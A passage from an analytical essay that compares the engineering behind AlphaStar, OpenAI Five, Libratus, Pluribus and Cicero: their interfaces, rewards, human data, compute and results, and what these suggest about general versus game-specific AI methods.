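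*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the final version of AlphaStar, which receives an overview map and a list of visible units with their properties, but no screen image. It has to move a virtual camera to an area to get full information about the enemy units there, much as a person does.

The team limited AlphaStar's speed, with advice from Blizzard and professional players. AlphaStar can take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and its commands reach the game about 110 milliseconds after the observation they are based on. It also chooses when to observe the game next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it may react late to unexpected events in between.

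### The parts of the network

AlphaZero's chess network has 4,672 outputs, one for each possible move. StarCraft II offers about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, far too many to list. AlphaStar therefore chooses an action in parts, and each choice depends on the ones before it:

P(action) = P(type) × P(units, given the type) × P(target, given the type and units)

As a made-up example, suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.3 to "attack", 0.5 to a certain group of soldiers given an attack, and 0.4 to a certain enemy building given an attack by those soldiers. The probability of the whole command is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06.

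Before it makes these choices, the network has to combine several kinds of information. Self-attention relates each unit in the list to all the others, however many there are. "Scatter connections" then place the information about each unit at its position on the map. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries information forward, so that an enemy base seen two minutes ago can still affect a decision. Finally, a pointer network selects which units in the list receive the command.

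Vinyals and colleagues measured the value of these parts by adding them one at a time to a player trained only on human games. The simplest version never beat the game's built-in "elite" opponent. Letting the player choose its own delays raised its win rate to 7%. Adding the pointer network then raised it to 36%, self-attention to 71% and scatter connections to 87%. All of these parts could be used in other games, and some came from language research, but the team selected and tuned the combination by testing it on StarCraft.

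### What human games contributed

AlphaStar first learned by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The team then trained it further on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. At this stage, before any reinforcement learning, AlphaStar was better than 84% of ranked human players.

The team kept using the human games afterwards because random exploration rarely finds a new strategy in StarCraft. A player that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Reinforcement learning will then discourage it from building aircraft, even if they would eventually be better.

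DeepMind used two techniques to prevent this. It penalized AlphaStar for moving too far from the choices the imitation-trained player would make. It also summarized the strategy from a human game, including the first 20 units and buildings, and sometimes rewarded AlphaStar for following it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to include in the summary required knowledge of StarCraft.

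The team tested these uses of human data in shorter training runs, with one race on one map. The ratings use a separate scale, on which a player that does nothing scores zero.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation-trained player | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
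| The same, with strategy summaries as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, the game's "very easy" built-in opponent scores 418, so AlphaStar without human data was worse than an opponent meant for beginners. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, had become superhuman at Go from random play two years earlier. The AlphaStar runs show that human games saved a very large amount of exploration, but they were too short to establish that StarCraft is impossible to learn without such games.

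### League training

Self-play has a further problem in StarCraft, where strategies can beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A player that practises only against the latest version of itself may cycle through these strategies without getting stronger overall.

DeepMind's remedy was the league, a population of players that train against one another. It had 12 learning agents, four for each race:

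- One main agent tries to beat everyone, and becomes the finished product.
- One main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents.
- Two league exploiters look for strategies that nobody in the league can handle.

The league regularly saves frozen copies of these agents as opponents, and by the end it had created almost 900. The exploiters can win with a trick that would fail against most opponents, since their purpose is to make the main agents fix a weakness. Each time the league saves a copy of a main exploiter, it resets the exploiter to the imitation-trained player, and the exploiter then searches for another weakness.

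For half of a main agent's games, the league favours opponents that the agent finds difficult:

weight = (1 − w)ᵖ

Here w is the agent's chance of beating the opponent, and p controls how strongly the rule favours hard opponents. If p is 1 and the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, so it will meet them in about 7%, 36% and 57% of these games. An opponent it always beats has a weight of zero.

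In the same short tests, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A rating alone can mislead, however. In a separate comparison, plain self-play was rated 1,519, close to the 1,540 of a mixture that also included older opponents. But its worst win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture, so it was forgetting how to beat strategies it had once mastered.

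The league could be used for other games, but it takes a lot of computing power. Each of the 12 agents trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days, or about 16,900 TPU-days in all. Thousands of CPU cores also ran the game, playing 16,000 matches at a time for each agent.

### The Grandmaster result and the fairness dispute

DeepMind tested AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, in 2019. The final version played 30 games with each race and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three. It ranked above 99.8% of active players.

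The finished AlphaStar was narrow even within StarCraft, with a separate network for each race. Blizzard changed the set of maps a few weeks before the test, and DeepMind didn't retrain AlphaStar for the new ones, so it played only on the four maps that remained from the old set of seven. This was within the rules, since human players can also exclude some maps.

An earlier version had already beaten the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each in December 2018. It played only one race on one map and could see all visible units at once, without moving a camera. A newer version that had to move a camera, trained for seven days, then lost to MaNa. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's January announcement, attributed the wins to better decisions, not to speed or the wider view.

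Korzekwa disagreed about speed after comparing recordings of the matches. AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute than MaNa, but MaNa's fastest moments came from repeatedly switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle. In each of its wins over MaNa, AlphaStar sustained nearly 500 actions per minute or more for at least five seconds of fighting. Korzekwa could not confidently find a professional who exceeded 400 to 450 in combat. This is good evidence that speed helped in those matches, but it doesn't show whether AlphaStar would have lost without it.

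Even the final limit is hard to compare with human speed. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (October 2019) explains that one of AlphaStar's actions can count as up to three on the game's counter. The limit of 22 actions in five seconds is therefore 264 actions per minute by DeepMind's count, but could be up to 792 by the game's.

Tests by Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the final version didn't depend on this speed. Halving the limit barely changed its rating, from 1,540 to 1,536, and removing the limit lowered it to 1,392. The researchers suggest that players without a limit spend their training perfecting small fights instead of learning varied strategies. The camera mattered more, since among players trained only by imitation, the version with a camera beat the elite opponent 87% of the time and the version without one 96%.

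The interface therefore affected how hard the task was and what a win meant. As part of the project, DeepMind had to design an interface specifically for StarCraft that professionals would accept as fair.

### What OpenAI Five received and controlled

OpenAI made different choices for Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) reports that OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values at every step. Most described up to 189 units, such as a unit's position, its recent health and whether it was attacking. Others gave the time until certain resources would appear, or showed which nearby ground a hero could cross. Hand-written code estimated a few values that the game does not show directly, such as whether an enemy was attacking a particular hero.

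The team said it did not use the screen image because it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computing required many times over.

Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. At each step, hand-written filters removed unavailable actions, and each copy then chose a main action, such as "attack" or a spell, followed by a delay, a target unit and a position. One spell moves a hero across the map, while most others are for nearby fights. This spell came up so rarely that the network would have had trouble learning to aim it with the outputs used for other spells, so the team gave it separate ones.

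OpenAI Five saw all its information at once, without a camera. Its designers also set its reaction time. OpenAI (2018) reported an average of 80 milliseconds that June, faster than any person. The final version averaged 217 milliseconds, close to the 250 that Berner and colleagues give for human visual reactions. The longer delay made matches fairer and let the game and the network run in parallel, which used the hardware more efficiently.

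### A reward written by hand

AlphaStar's main reward was the result of the game. OpenAI Five did not learn from human games, so the team gave it more guidance through a detailed reward, based on what its members knew about Dota. Here are some of the 20 or so entries:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Losing the courier that carries items | −2 |
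| Dying | −1 |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 |

Heroes grow stronger during a game, so most of the reward would otherwise come near the end. The team multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. It also subtracted the enemy team's average reward. A setting called team spirit controlled how much the heroes shared:

final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

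Suppose a hero gains 300 gold 20 minutes into a game and its teammates gain nothing. The gold is worth 300 × 0.006 = 1.8, which the time adjustment reduces to 1.8 × 0.6² = 0.65. If τ is 0.5, the hero receives about 0.39 and each teammate about 0.06, before the subtraction for the other team. OpenAI started training with a low τ, so that each hero could learn from its own actions, and later raised it to 1.

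The team also tried a small training run in which the reward depended only on whether the agent won or lost. The agent learned much more slowly, but it still came to beat OpenAI's hand-written Dota program consistently. The detailed reward therefore saved computing, perhaps a lot, but wasn't needed for basic competence. Nobody has shown that an agent trained this way could have reached the level of world champions.

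### Scripts and missing heroes

Hand-written rules, rather than the neural network, controlled which items OpenAI Five bought and kept ready for use, which abilities it improved, and how its courier moved. The team had started with many scripted actions and moved them to the network one by one. Each transfer took engineering work and could go wrong, since the network might quickly learn never to use the new action. The team stopped making these transfers when the system became superhuman with some scripts still in place.

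Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five supported only 17. It also played without items that let one player control several units. The smaller pool made hero selection simpler. Two teams of five can be drawn from 17 heroes in 4,900,896 ways, so OpenAI could calculate the network's predicted chance of winning for every combination. A small search program then used these predictions to select heroes before a match.

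It is unclear how much work the other 100 heroes would have taken. When Berner and colleagues tested early training with a pool of 80 heroes, learning slowed by only about 20%. But OpenAI wrote in its account of the final match that it had spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. With the new heroes, the system played at roughly the level of the top 5% of players, which was not good enough to face professionals, so the early test may not predict how much work it takes to reach the highest level.

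### Surgery on a trained network

Valve regularly changes Dota 2's heroes, items and map, and OpenAI's team was also adding inputs and actions to its network. Each change could alter the network's shape, so that its trained parameters no longer fitted. The team developed techniques, which it called "surgery", to avoid restarting training each time.

The simplest case is a new input. Suppose part of the network calculates 0.5 × health + 0.2 × gold. With a health of 10 and gold of 5, the output is 6. The team then adds a third input, the time until a resource appears, with a weight of zero. The output is still 6, so the player performs exactly as well as before, and further training can move the weight away from zero if the new input helps.

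Other changes were harder. When the team doubled the size of the network's memory, it set the new weights to small random values, because zeros would have made the new parts identical. It introduced new actions in a few training games, then in more. The network kept obsolete inputs because the team's tools could not easily remove them.

Deciding which parameters to keep had required a lot of manual work. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, automated this by tracing which inputs affect which parameters. When they added 12 features for each hero, their method carried over 98.68% of the parameters. The faster of its two versions took about 38 seconds on a CPU.

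OpenAI performed about 20 major surgeries in ten months. Training from scratch took about two months, so restarting after every change would have taken about 40 months. Berner and colleagues call this a naive comparison because they would probably have made fewer changes if each one had required a restart. Surgery also let them move to a new version of Dota only eight days before their most important match.

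Surgery is an example of transferring a trained player's skill to a slightly different game. It worked because nearly everything stayed the same and engineers figured out how the old network corresponded to the new one.

A Dota AI needs maintenance for as long as Valve keeps changing the game. Go and chess have stable rules, so a finished AI for either game doesn't need this upkeep.

### Match results and retraining

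OpenAI Five lost both of its games against professionals at The International, the main Dota tournament, in August 2018. On April 13, 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but that counts 3,140 abandoned games as wins, and without them the figure is about 99%. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning a total of 42 games.

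By the match against OG, training OpenAI Five had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ calculations per second for a day. The total covers only the calculations that updated the network, on hardware that accounted for about 30% of the cost. Running the game and choosing the moves cost more. In total, OpenAI Five played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota.

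In May 2019, the team started training a new network from random parameters with the final code and settings. This run, called Rerun, took about two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, a fifth of what the original run used. The new network won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

Rerun helps separate the resources needed to train a player from those needed to find out how to train it. Once people had worked out the observations, rewards and settings, training a stronger player took much less compute. A report on Rerun alone would have made Dota look like a fairly simple application of a known method. The comparison is not exact, because surgery seems to have kept the original network from playing as well as it could have.

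### Standard methods and a robot hand

There is also a strong case that most of the important engineering was general-purpose. OpenAI Five learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. OpenAI had expected to need new ideas for planning over long periods, but found that it mainly needed more computing power. It said that most of its research effort went into reaching and using this scale.

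Much of that effort went into Rapid, OpenAI's software for running PPO on thousands of machines. Rapid works with any task that follows the conventions of Gym, a common interface between learning programs and simulated environments. The Dota team made the game follow these conventions by writing software that attached to the running game, and Valve added a faster way to extract the game's state.

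OpenAI also used OpenAI Five's training system to teach a robot hand to turn a block to a chosen position. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, report that they used OpenAI Five's version of PPO "without any modifications" and needed little tuning. The task has almost nothing in common with Dota, so this is strong evidence that the work on the algorithm and training software was shared across tasks.

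The rest of the work was new. Andrychowicz and colleagues needed a simulator of the hand, which they adjusted to match the real one. They randomly varied friction, weight and other properties so that the skill would transfer to a physical robot. They trained a separate network to locate the block using three cameras. They also wrote a new reward, much simpler than Dota's, that gave points for turning the block the right way, a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for dropping the block. Four of the project's 16 authors also worked on Dota, so some experience was shared as well.

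Vinyals and colleagues make a similar case for AlphaStar, arguing that its network can handle any combination of images, lists and sets, that its way of choosing actions suits any task with similarly structured commands, and that the league would work in any multiplayer game. They add that imitation needs many human demonstrations. These claims are plausible, but the StarCraft results don't show whether the methods work in a second game, whereas Rapid was tested on a second task, controlling a robot hand.

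### The five kinds of effort compared

| Kind of effort | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | 42 authors, including a professional player; November 2016 to October 2019 | 25 authors; first working agent in March 2017, win over OG in April 2019 |
| Algorithm and architecture | Mostly general parts, tuned on StarCraft; new league training | Standard PPO and LSTM; inputs and outputs arranged for Dota; surgery |
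| Interface | Unit list, map and camera; speed limits set with Blizzard and professionals | About 16,000 values per step; action filters; help from Valve |
| Human data and game knowledge | 971,000 human games; summaries of human strategies | Hand-written reward; scripts for items, abilities and courier; 17 heroes |
| Computing and training infrastructure | 12 agents, each on 32 TPUs for 44 days | About 770 petaflop/s-days over ten months; Rapid, also used for the robot hand |

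Much of the teams' work on algorithms and infrastructure could be reused, but most of the interface and game knowledge could not. Neither team published its hours, so we can't say which share was larger.

Both teams had to train a player that could take thousands of actions before it learned whether it had won. DeepMind dealt with this by training AlphaStar on human games, and OpenAI by using a detailed reward and scripts. OpenAI Five therefore learned without human games, but it still relied on a lot of human knowledge.

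This is evidence against the simplest version of the general-methods reading, because Go systems had almost stopped using human data and expert advice, but the systems for these harder games used them again. OpenAI's run that rewarded only winning suggests that more computing could replace some of this knowledge, as Sutton would predict, but in 2019 both teams found it more efficient to supply the knowledge themselves.

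The finished players were narrow, which gives some support to the services model. AlphaStar used a separate network for each StarCraft race, and OpenAI Five could play only 17 Dota heroes. Rapid, OpenAI's training system, also fits Drexler's description of development tools that serve many products. But people still did all the work of turning those tools into a player.

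## The engineering behind Libratus, Pluribus and Cicero

Unlike AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, the strongest poker programs search during play, but they need a different kind of search from AlphaGo's. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built two of them. Libratus beat four professionals at two-player poker in January 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Brown then helped build Meta's Cicero, which ranked high among human players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022. Because Brown worked on all three, comparing them helps show what researchers can carry over from one game to the next.

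### Why the search used in Go fails in poker

Libratus and Pluribus play no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting, and players can bet up to all of their chips.

Techniques from chess and Go are ineffective in poker because the players hide information from each other, as Brown and Sandholm explain in *Libratus*. Their later paper on Pluribus, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, illustrates the problem with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses in secret and the second then replies. A search like AlphaZero's would look one move ahead and give each choice a fixed value, assuming the opponent plays well from there. A good opponent picks each option a third of the time, so all three choices have a value of zero, and the search might choose rock every time. The opponent could then switch to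 paper and always win. The search fails because the value of rock depends on how often the player chooses it.

The value of a poker bet varies in the same way, so a program has to work out how it would play every hand it could have, not just the one it holds. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, add that the best strategy for one part of a game can depend on the strategy for parts the players never reached. A poker program therefore can't work from the current position alone, as a Go program can.

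Poker programs usually aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and takes turns going first will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

### The three parts of Libratus

The two-player game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for a computer to visit even once. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm describe a simplified game that included only some bet sizes, since bets of $100 and $101 call for almost the same reply. It also treated similar hands as identical in the last two betting rounds, which reduced 2.4 billion situations in the final round to 1.25 million groups.

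Libratus then played the simplified game against itself to compute a complete strategy, called the blueprint. The algorithm, counterfactual regret minimization, keeps a running total for every action in every situation:

new regret = old regret + value of the action − average value of the current strategy

For example, suppose the program folds, calls and raises equally often. In one practice hand, folding would have been worth −100, calling 80 and raising 140. The average is 40, so the three regrets change by −140, +40 and +100. If all three started at zero, the program now stops folding in this situation and calls 29% of the time and raises 71%, in proportion to the positive regrets. Over a very large number of hands, the average of all these strategies approaches an equilibrium of the simplified game.

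The second part of Libratus took over no later than the third betting round. It built a more detailed version of the rest of the hand, without grouping any cards, and solved it during play. The new strategy had to fit the rest of the blueprint, or opponents could have exploited it by changing how they played earlier in the hand. Brown and Sandholm therefore gave the imagined opponent in the solved game a choice with each possible hand: play on, or take a payment equal to what that hand would earn against the blueprint.

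Suppose a pair of aces would earn $300 against the blueprint. If a new strategy let aces earn $350, the imagined opponent would play on and Libratus would lose an extra $50. The calculation therefore favours strategies that keep each hand at or below its old value. Brown and Sandholm proved that the method still works when the estimated payments are slightly wrong: if every estimate is within $10 of the truth, a perfect opponent can gain at most $20 more than it could against the best strategy that leaves the rest of the blueprint unchanged.

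In these later rounds, Libratus also solved the game again whenever an opponent bet an amount that was not on its list, instead of treating a bet of $150 as if it were $100 or $200. In a small test version of poker, solving the game again reduced a perfect opponent's maximum gain from 1,465 to 119 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

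The third part repaired the blueprint overnight. After each day of the match, Libratus picked three first-round bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from the sizes on its list, and computed replies to them. The replies were equilibrium strategies, so they did not depend on the habits of particular opponents.

Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals in 20 days, beating each of them and winning by an average of 147 units per hand overall. In an earlier test against Baby Tartanian8, the best previous poker program, the blueprint alone lost by 8 units per hand, which is within the margin of error. With the second part added, Libratus won by 63.

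Brown and Sandholm write that their techniques "are not specific to poker" and use no human data or expert knowledge. This describes regret minimization and re-solving the game during play, which need only a game's rules and payoffs, but it describes the finished system less well. They chose most of the bet sizes by analysing earlier poker programs, and they grouped hands much as two of their own previous champion programs had. The overnight repairs also relied on human opponents to reveal the gaps. To use Libratus for another game, someone would have to design a new simplified game, which is the part of the system that used most of the poker knowledge.

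### What Pluribus changed for six players

With more than two players, playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose. If six players each compute an equilibrium separately, their six strategies may not form an equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm therefore stopped aiming for an equilibrium and tried to build a program that consistently beat strong professionals.

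They kept the blueprint and the regret algorithm but had to change the search. Libratus searched to the end of the hand, and the computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of players. Pluribus often stops earlier. At each stopping point, every player still in the hand chooses one of four ways to continue: the blueprint, or a version of it that folds more, calls more or raises more. This addresses the rock-paper-scissors problem, because a strategy that is too predictable will do badly against at least one of the four. Brown and Sandholm (2019) estimate in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that stopping early reduced the computing and memory required by a factor of at least 100,000.

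Like the later ReBeL, Pluribus keeps a probability for each hand that each player might hold. Suppose its own strategy would raise 90% of the time with a pair of aces and 10% of the time with a weaker hand. When an opponent raises, Pluribus multiplies the odds that they hold the aces rather than the weaker hand by nine. This assumes that opponents play as Pluribus would, which can be wrong. Brown and Sandholm accepted that risk because methods with firmer guarantees tend to do worse in practice.

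In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won over $1 million. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In a second experiment, one professional at a time faced five copies of Pluribus, and the copies won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. Both results are statistically significant but imprecise, even though the researchers used a statistical method to remove much of the luck. Pluribus's win rate stayed fairly steady over the 12 days of the main experiment, which suggests that the professionals did not find a weakness they could exploit.

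### The cost of Pluribus

According to Carnegie Mellon University, Libratus used about 15 million core hours (one core running for one hour) to develop its strategies and 1,400 processor cores during matches. Pluribus computed its blueprint in eight days on a single server, using 12,400 core hours, and played on 28 cores. Brown and Sandholm estimated that the blueprint cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. At the same price per core hour, developing Libratus's strategies would have cost about $174,000.

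The $144 covers one training run and leaves out salaries, earlier versions and failed experiments. More work also went into the system than the size of the team suggests. The paper has two authors, and Brown wrote the code, but most of that code came from earlier work on solving games in Sandholm's laboratory. Like OpenAI's Rerun, Pluribus was cheap to train partly because people had already spent years working out how to do it.

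Pluribus is also highly specific to poker. Brown and Sandholm decided by hand which raise sizes it could use, from one to 14 depending on the situation, after seeing which sizes earlier versions preferred. They grouped similar hands for the blueprint using features designed for poker. A system can therefore need little computing power and still not be general. AlphaZero needed far more hardware, but its method transferred to other games much more easily than Pluribus's could have. ReBeL later played two-player poker with less built-in knowledge, but it was a new system.

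### Why Cicero needed human games

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate in private, two at a time, then all reveal their orders at the same time. A unit usually needs support from another unit to take a defended territory, so players depend on non-binding agreements.

Libratus and Pluribus could learn without human games, but this doesn't work in Diplomacy. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain that self-play can settle on conventions that people don't share, and that even unlimited computing power would not fix this. They had already seen this problem in Diplomacy without conversation, where a self-play program that was superhuman in a two-player version did badly in games with several human players.

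AlphaStar's developers used human games mainly to avoid a very long search for good strategies. Cicero's developers needed them because the best move depends on how people behave, including whom they trust and what they mean by a message. Sutton's lesson that computing eventually replaces human knowledge applies less well to a task like this, because the system has to learn facts about people.

### One turn of Cicero

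Suppose Cicero is playing France and is in a fight with England that hurts them both. It has proposed a truce, and England has just replied.

Cicero first predicts what the other players will do. A model trained on human games reads the board and the conversation and estimates how likely people would be to give various orders. A planning algorithm called piKL then adjusts these estimates, because people also tend to choose what is good for them:

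probability of an action ∝ h × e^(Q/λ)

Here h is the probability from the human model, Q is the action's expected score, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows the human model. Suppose the human model gives England an 80% chance of retreating, with an expected score of 0.10, and a 20% chance of attacking, with an expected score of 0.16. The predicted chance of an attack rises to 65% if λ is 0.03, but only to 23% if λ is 0.3. Cicero uses a range of values for λ to account for uncertainty about how calculating each opponent is.

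Bakhtin and colleagues show how Cicero's plan changes with England's reply. If England agrees to the truce, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw, and it pulls back its own. If the reply is hostile, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack, so it attacks first. If England agrees only on condition that Cicero moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, the planning algorithm finds that this would leave Cicero too exposed, so Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps the armies where they are.

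Cicero then chooses its own orders by comparing up to 35 options against 1,000 sampled combinations of what the other players might do. It also chooses orders for England, from among those England might plausibly accept. Together these two sets of orders form an intent, the plan that the next message should express.

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes several possible messages based on the intent, the board and the conversation so far. Filters reject the bad ones, and Cicero sends one that passes. Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest version when the negotiation period ends. Its messages are mostly honest when it sends them because it bases them on the moves it plans to make, although it may change the plan later.

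### How the team labelled and filtered messages

Cicero's training data came from 125,261 games on the website webDiplomacy. Players exchanged about 12.9 million messages in 40,408 of those games. To teach the language model to follow a plan, the team needed to know the plan behind each message, which the records don't include. A player's final orders are a poor guide to it, since the player may have lied or changed plans.

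The team therefore trained another model to predict orders from conversations, using only turns in which players seemed truthful. To find lies, the team estimated how likely one player was to begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. To label a message, the team cut off the conversation at that point and added two invented messages in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders. The orders the model predicted became the label. In a small set of messages that the team had labelled by hand, these methods raised the share of correct labels from 77% to 97%.

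Experts judged 93% of the resulting language model's messages to be consistent with the plan and 37% to be of high quality. For a simpler model that saw only the conversation, the figures were 76% and 21%.

The language model still made many mistakes, and the team built several kinds of filter to catch them:

- Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense. The team trained them on human messages and deliberately damaged ones, with the wrong place names, for example, or wrong numbers of armies.
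- Another filter rejected messages that made Cicero's planned orders seem less likely.
- A third estimated how each message would affect Cicero's expected score, to avoid telling a victim about an attack.
- Hand-written rules blocked repeated messages, offensive language and about 100 words and phrases such as "timezone" and "previous game", which often led the model to make things up.

In live games, the 16 classifiers together rejected 53% of the messages they checked. Yet Cicero scored slightly better without the classifiers in simulated games against six programs that imitated people. Bakhtin and colleagues consider this a poor test because those programs cooperated with anyone who sent them many messages. The researchers did not repeat the comparison with human opponents, so we don't know how much the classifiers contributed to Cicero's results.

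### The role of expert players

The paper has 26 authors. Nineteen worked on the algorithms, code and experiments, two collected data and two managed the team. The other three, Andrew Goff, Karthik Konath and Markus Zijlstra, provided expertise in Diplomacy.

Experts wrote sample messages for Cicero to imitate at the start of a game, which improved its opening messages in a blind test. They also judged whether more than 3,000 of Cicero's messages made sense, and the team used these judgments to tune and test the filters. Knowledge of the game also shaped Cicero's rules for when to send messages. For example, strong players send far more messages than average ones, so Cicero tried to contact every player every turn in the first two years of each game.

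AlphaStar's team also included a professional player. Cicero's experts did more of the training work because no program could reliably tell whether a message about Diplomacy made sense.

### How well Cicero played

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who did not know they were facing a program. It averaged 25.8% of the available points per game, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, second among the 19 who played at least five, and first in a tournament with 21 participants.

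This is the record of a strong human player. Cicero ranked tenth of 83 in the full table. Six of the nine people above it had played only one game, which is weak evidence of skill, but one averaged 35% over 11 games. Meta AI accurately called Cicero the first AI to play Diplomacy at a human level. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* contrasts this with Go, where the best programs now beat any human. The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes, and they expect slower games to be harder for it.

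Cicero is therefore weaker evidence than AlphaZero about what it takes to build a superhuman player, but it is still good evidence about the engineering a strong player required in 2022.

### A hand-structured hybrid

Soon after Meta announced Cicero, the scientist Gary Marcus and the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis analysed it in Communications of the ACM. They were impressed by how it combined language with action, but they argued that much of its success came from hand-crafting. People had designed its many modules before any training began and had built special datasets for several of them. They thought this made Cicero more like older, rule-based AI than like systems that learn everything in a single network.

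Marcus and Davis doubted that Cicero would generalize. AlphaZero would need little new human work to play Go on a 20-by-20 board, because it could generate its own training games. But they guessed that Cicero would have to start almost from scratch to play Diplomacy on a map of Europe in 1400, and that its developers would have to wait for people to play another 125,000 games.

They were right that Cicero was bound to one game, but probably too pessimistic about the new map. A language model that already knew how people make offers and break promises might need far fewer examples to learn new place names, though nobody has published a test of this. Some of Cicero's parts are also less specific to Diplomacy than the full system. Bakhtin and colleagues started with an existing language model, and they report that piKL predicts strong human players better than imitation alone in chess, Go and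 the card game Hanabi as well as in Diplomacy.

Meta's announcement called Cicero a breakthrough towards AI that has mastered negotiation, persuasion and cooperation. The paper more cautiously presents Diplomacy as a good setting for studying these skills, and it notes as a limitation that Cicero planned its conversations only in terms of the current turn. Cicero did not model how a message might affect a relationship later in the game, and its intents could not represent a question or an explanation.

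### Brown's later view

Brown has since discussed why poker researchers were slow to use search, which chess and Go programs had relied on for years. Poker research had grown out of game theory, and experiments with search took more computing. The annual computer poker competition also limited computing during play, so a program designed to win it could not search much. Above all, people did not expect search to make so much difference.

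Some of the differences between poker programs and Go programs therefore came from the habits and contests of separate research communities, not from the games. This gives some support to critics of the services model, who expect specialised methods to give way to general ones. In 2023 Brown joined OpenAI to work on generalising the methods from poker and Diplomacy.

His three game systems show that search can be used in very different games and that each new use took a lot of work. All three calculate during play to improve on a strategy they learned beforehand, as AlphaZero does. But Libratus needed protection against opponents who change strategy, Pluribus had to stop searching before the end of the hand, and Cicero had to stay close to human behaviour.

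### The five kinds of effort compared

| Kind of effort | Libratus | Pluribus | Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | 2 authors, building on earlier poker programs | 2 authors, with most of the code from earlier work | 26 authors, including 3 Diplomacy experts |
| Algorithm and architecture | Regret minimization, solving again during play, overnight repair | Faster regret minimization, search that stops early | Language model, piKL planning, self-play, 16 classifiers |
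| Interface | List of bet sizes, groups of similar hands | Up to 14 raise sizes chosen by hand, groups of similar hands | Encoded board, orders written as text, rules for when to send messages |
| Human data and game knowledge | Rules, bet sizes from earlier programs and from opponents | Rules, poker features for grouping hands | 125,261 games, 12.9 million messages, over 3,000 expert judgments, hand-written filters |
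| Computing and training infrastructure | About 15 million core hours, 1,400 cores in matches | 12,400 core hours, 28 cores in matches | 256 GPUs to train the language model, seven machines in matches |

### Difficulty or distance from earlier games

Six-player poker is harder than two-player poker because the game is larger and theory gives less help. Yet the two researchers who built Libratus used less than a thousandth as much computing for the Pluribus blueprint. The work required depended on more than the game's difficulty, since they already had most of the code and had recently developed a two-player version of the early-stopping search.

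Diplomacy differed much more from the games earlier systems had played. Meta's researchers had already built strong programs for Diplomacy without conversation, and Cicero reused much of their planning and self-play. Most of the new data, labels and filters were for talking with people, which no earlier game system had done as freely.

How much a game differs from earlier ones therefore explains the engineering effort better than how hard it is, though this rests on only three systems. Diplomacy with conversation is both harder than poker and less like earlier work, so only the two poker programs help to separate the explanations. Better algorithms also reduced the computing that Pluribus needed, and neither team published its working hours.

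In the earlier sum, k is the work of adapting methods to a new class of game. Poker researchers had done most of this work before Pluribus, while Cicero's team had to do much of it themselves. If effort does depend on distance from earlier work, new services should take little effort when they resemble existing ones. The effort needed to build a comprehensive set would then depend on how many tasks are as far from earlier work as Diplomacy was from poker.

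## The falling cost of building a game player and the work AI now does

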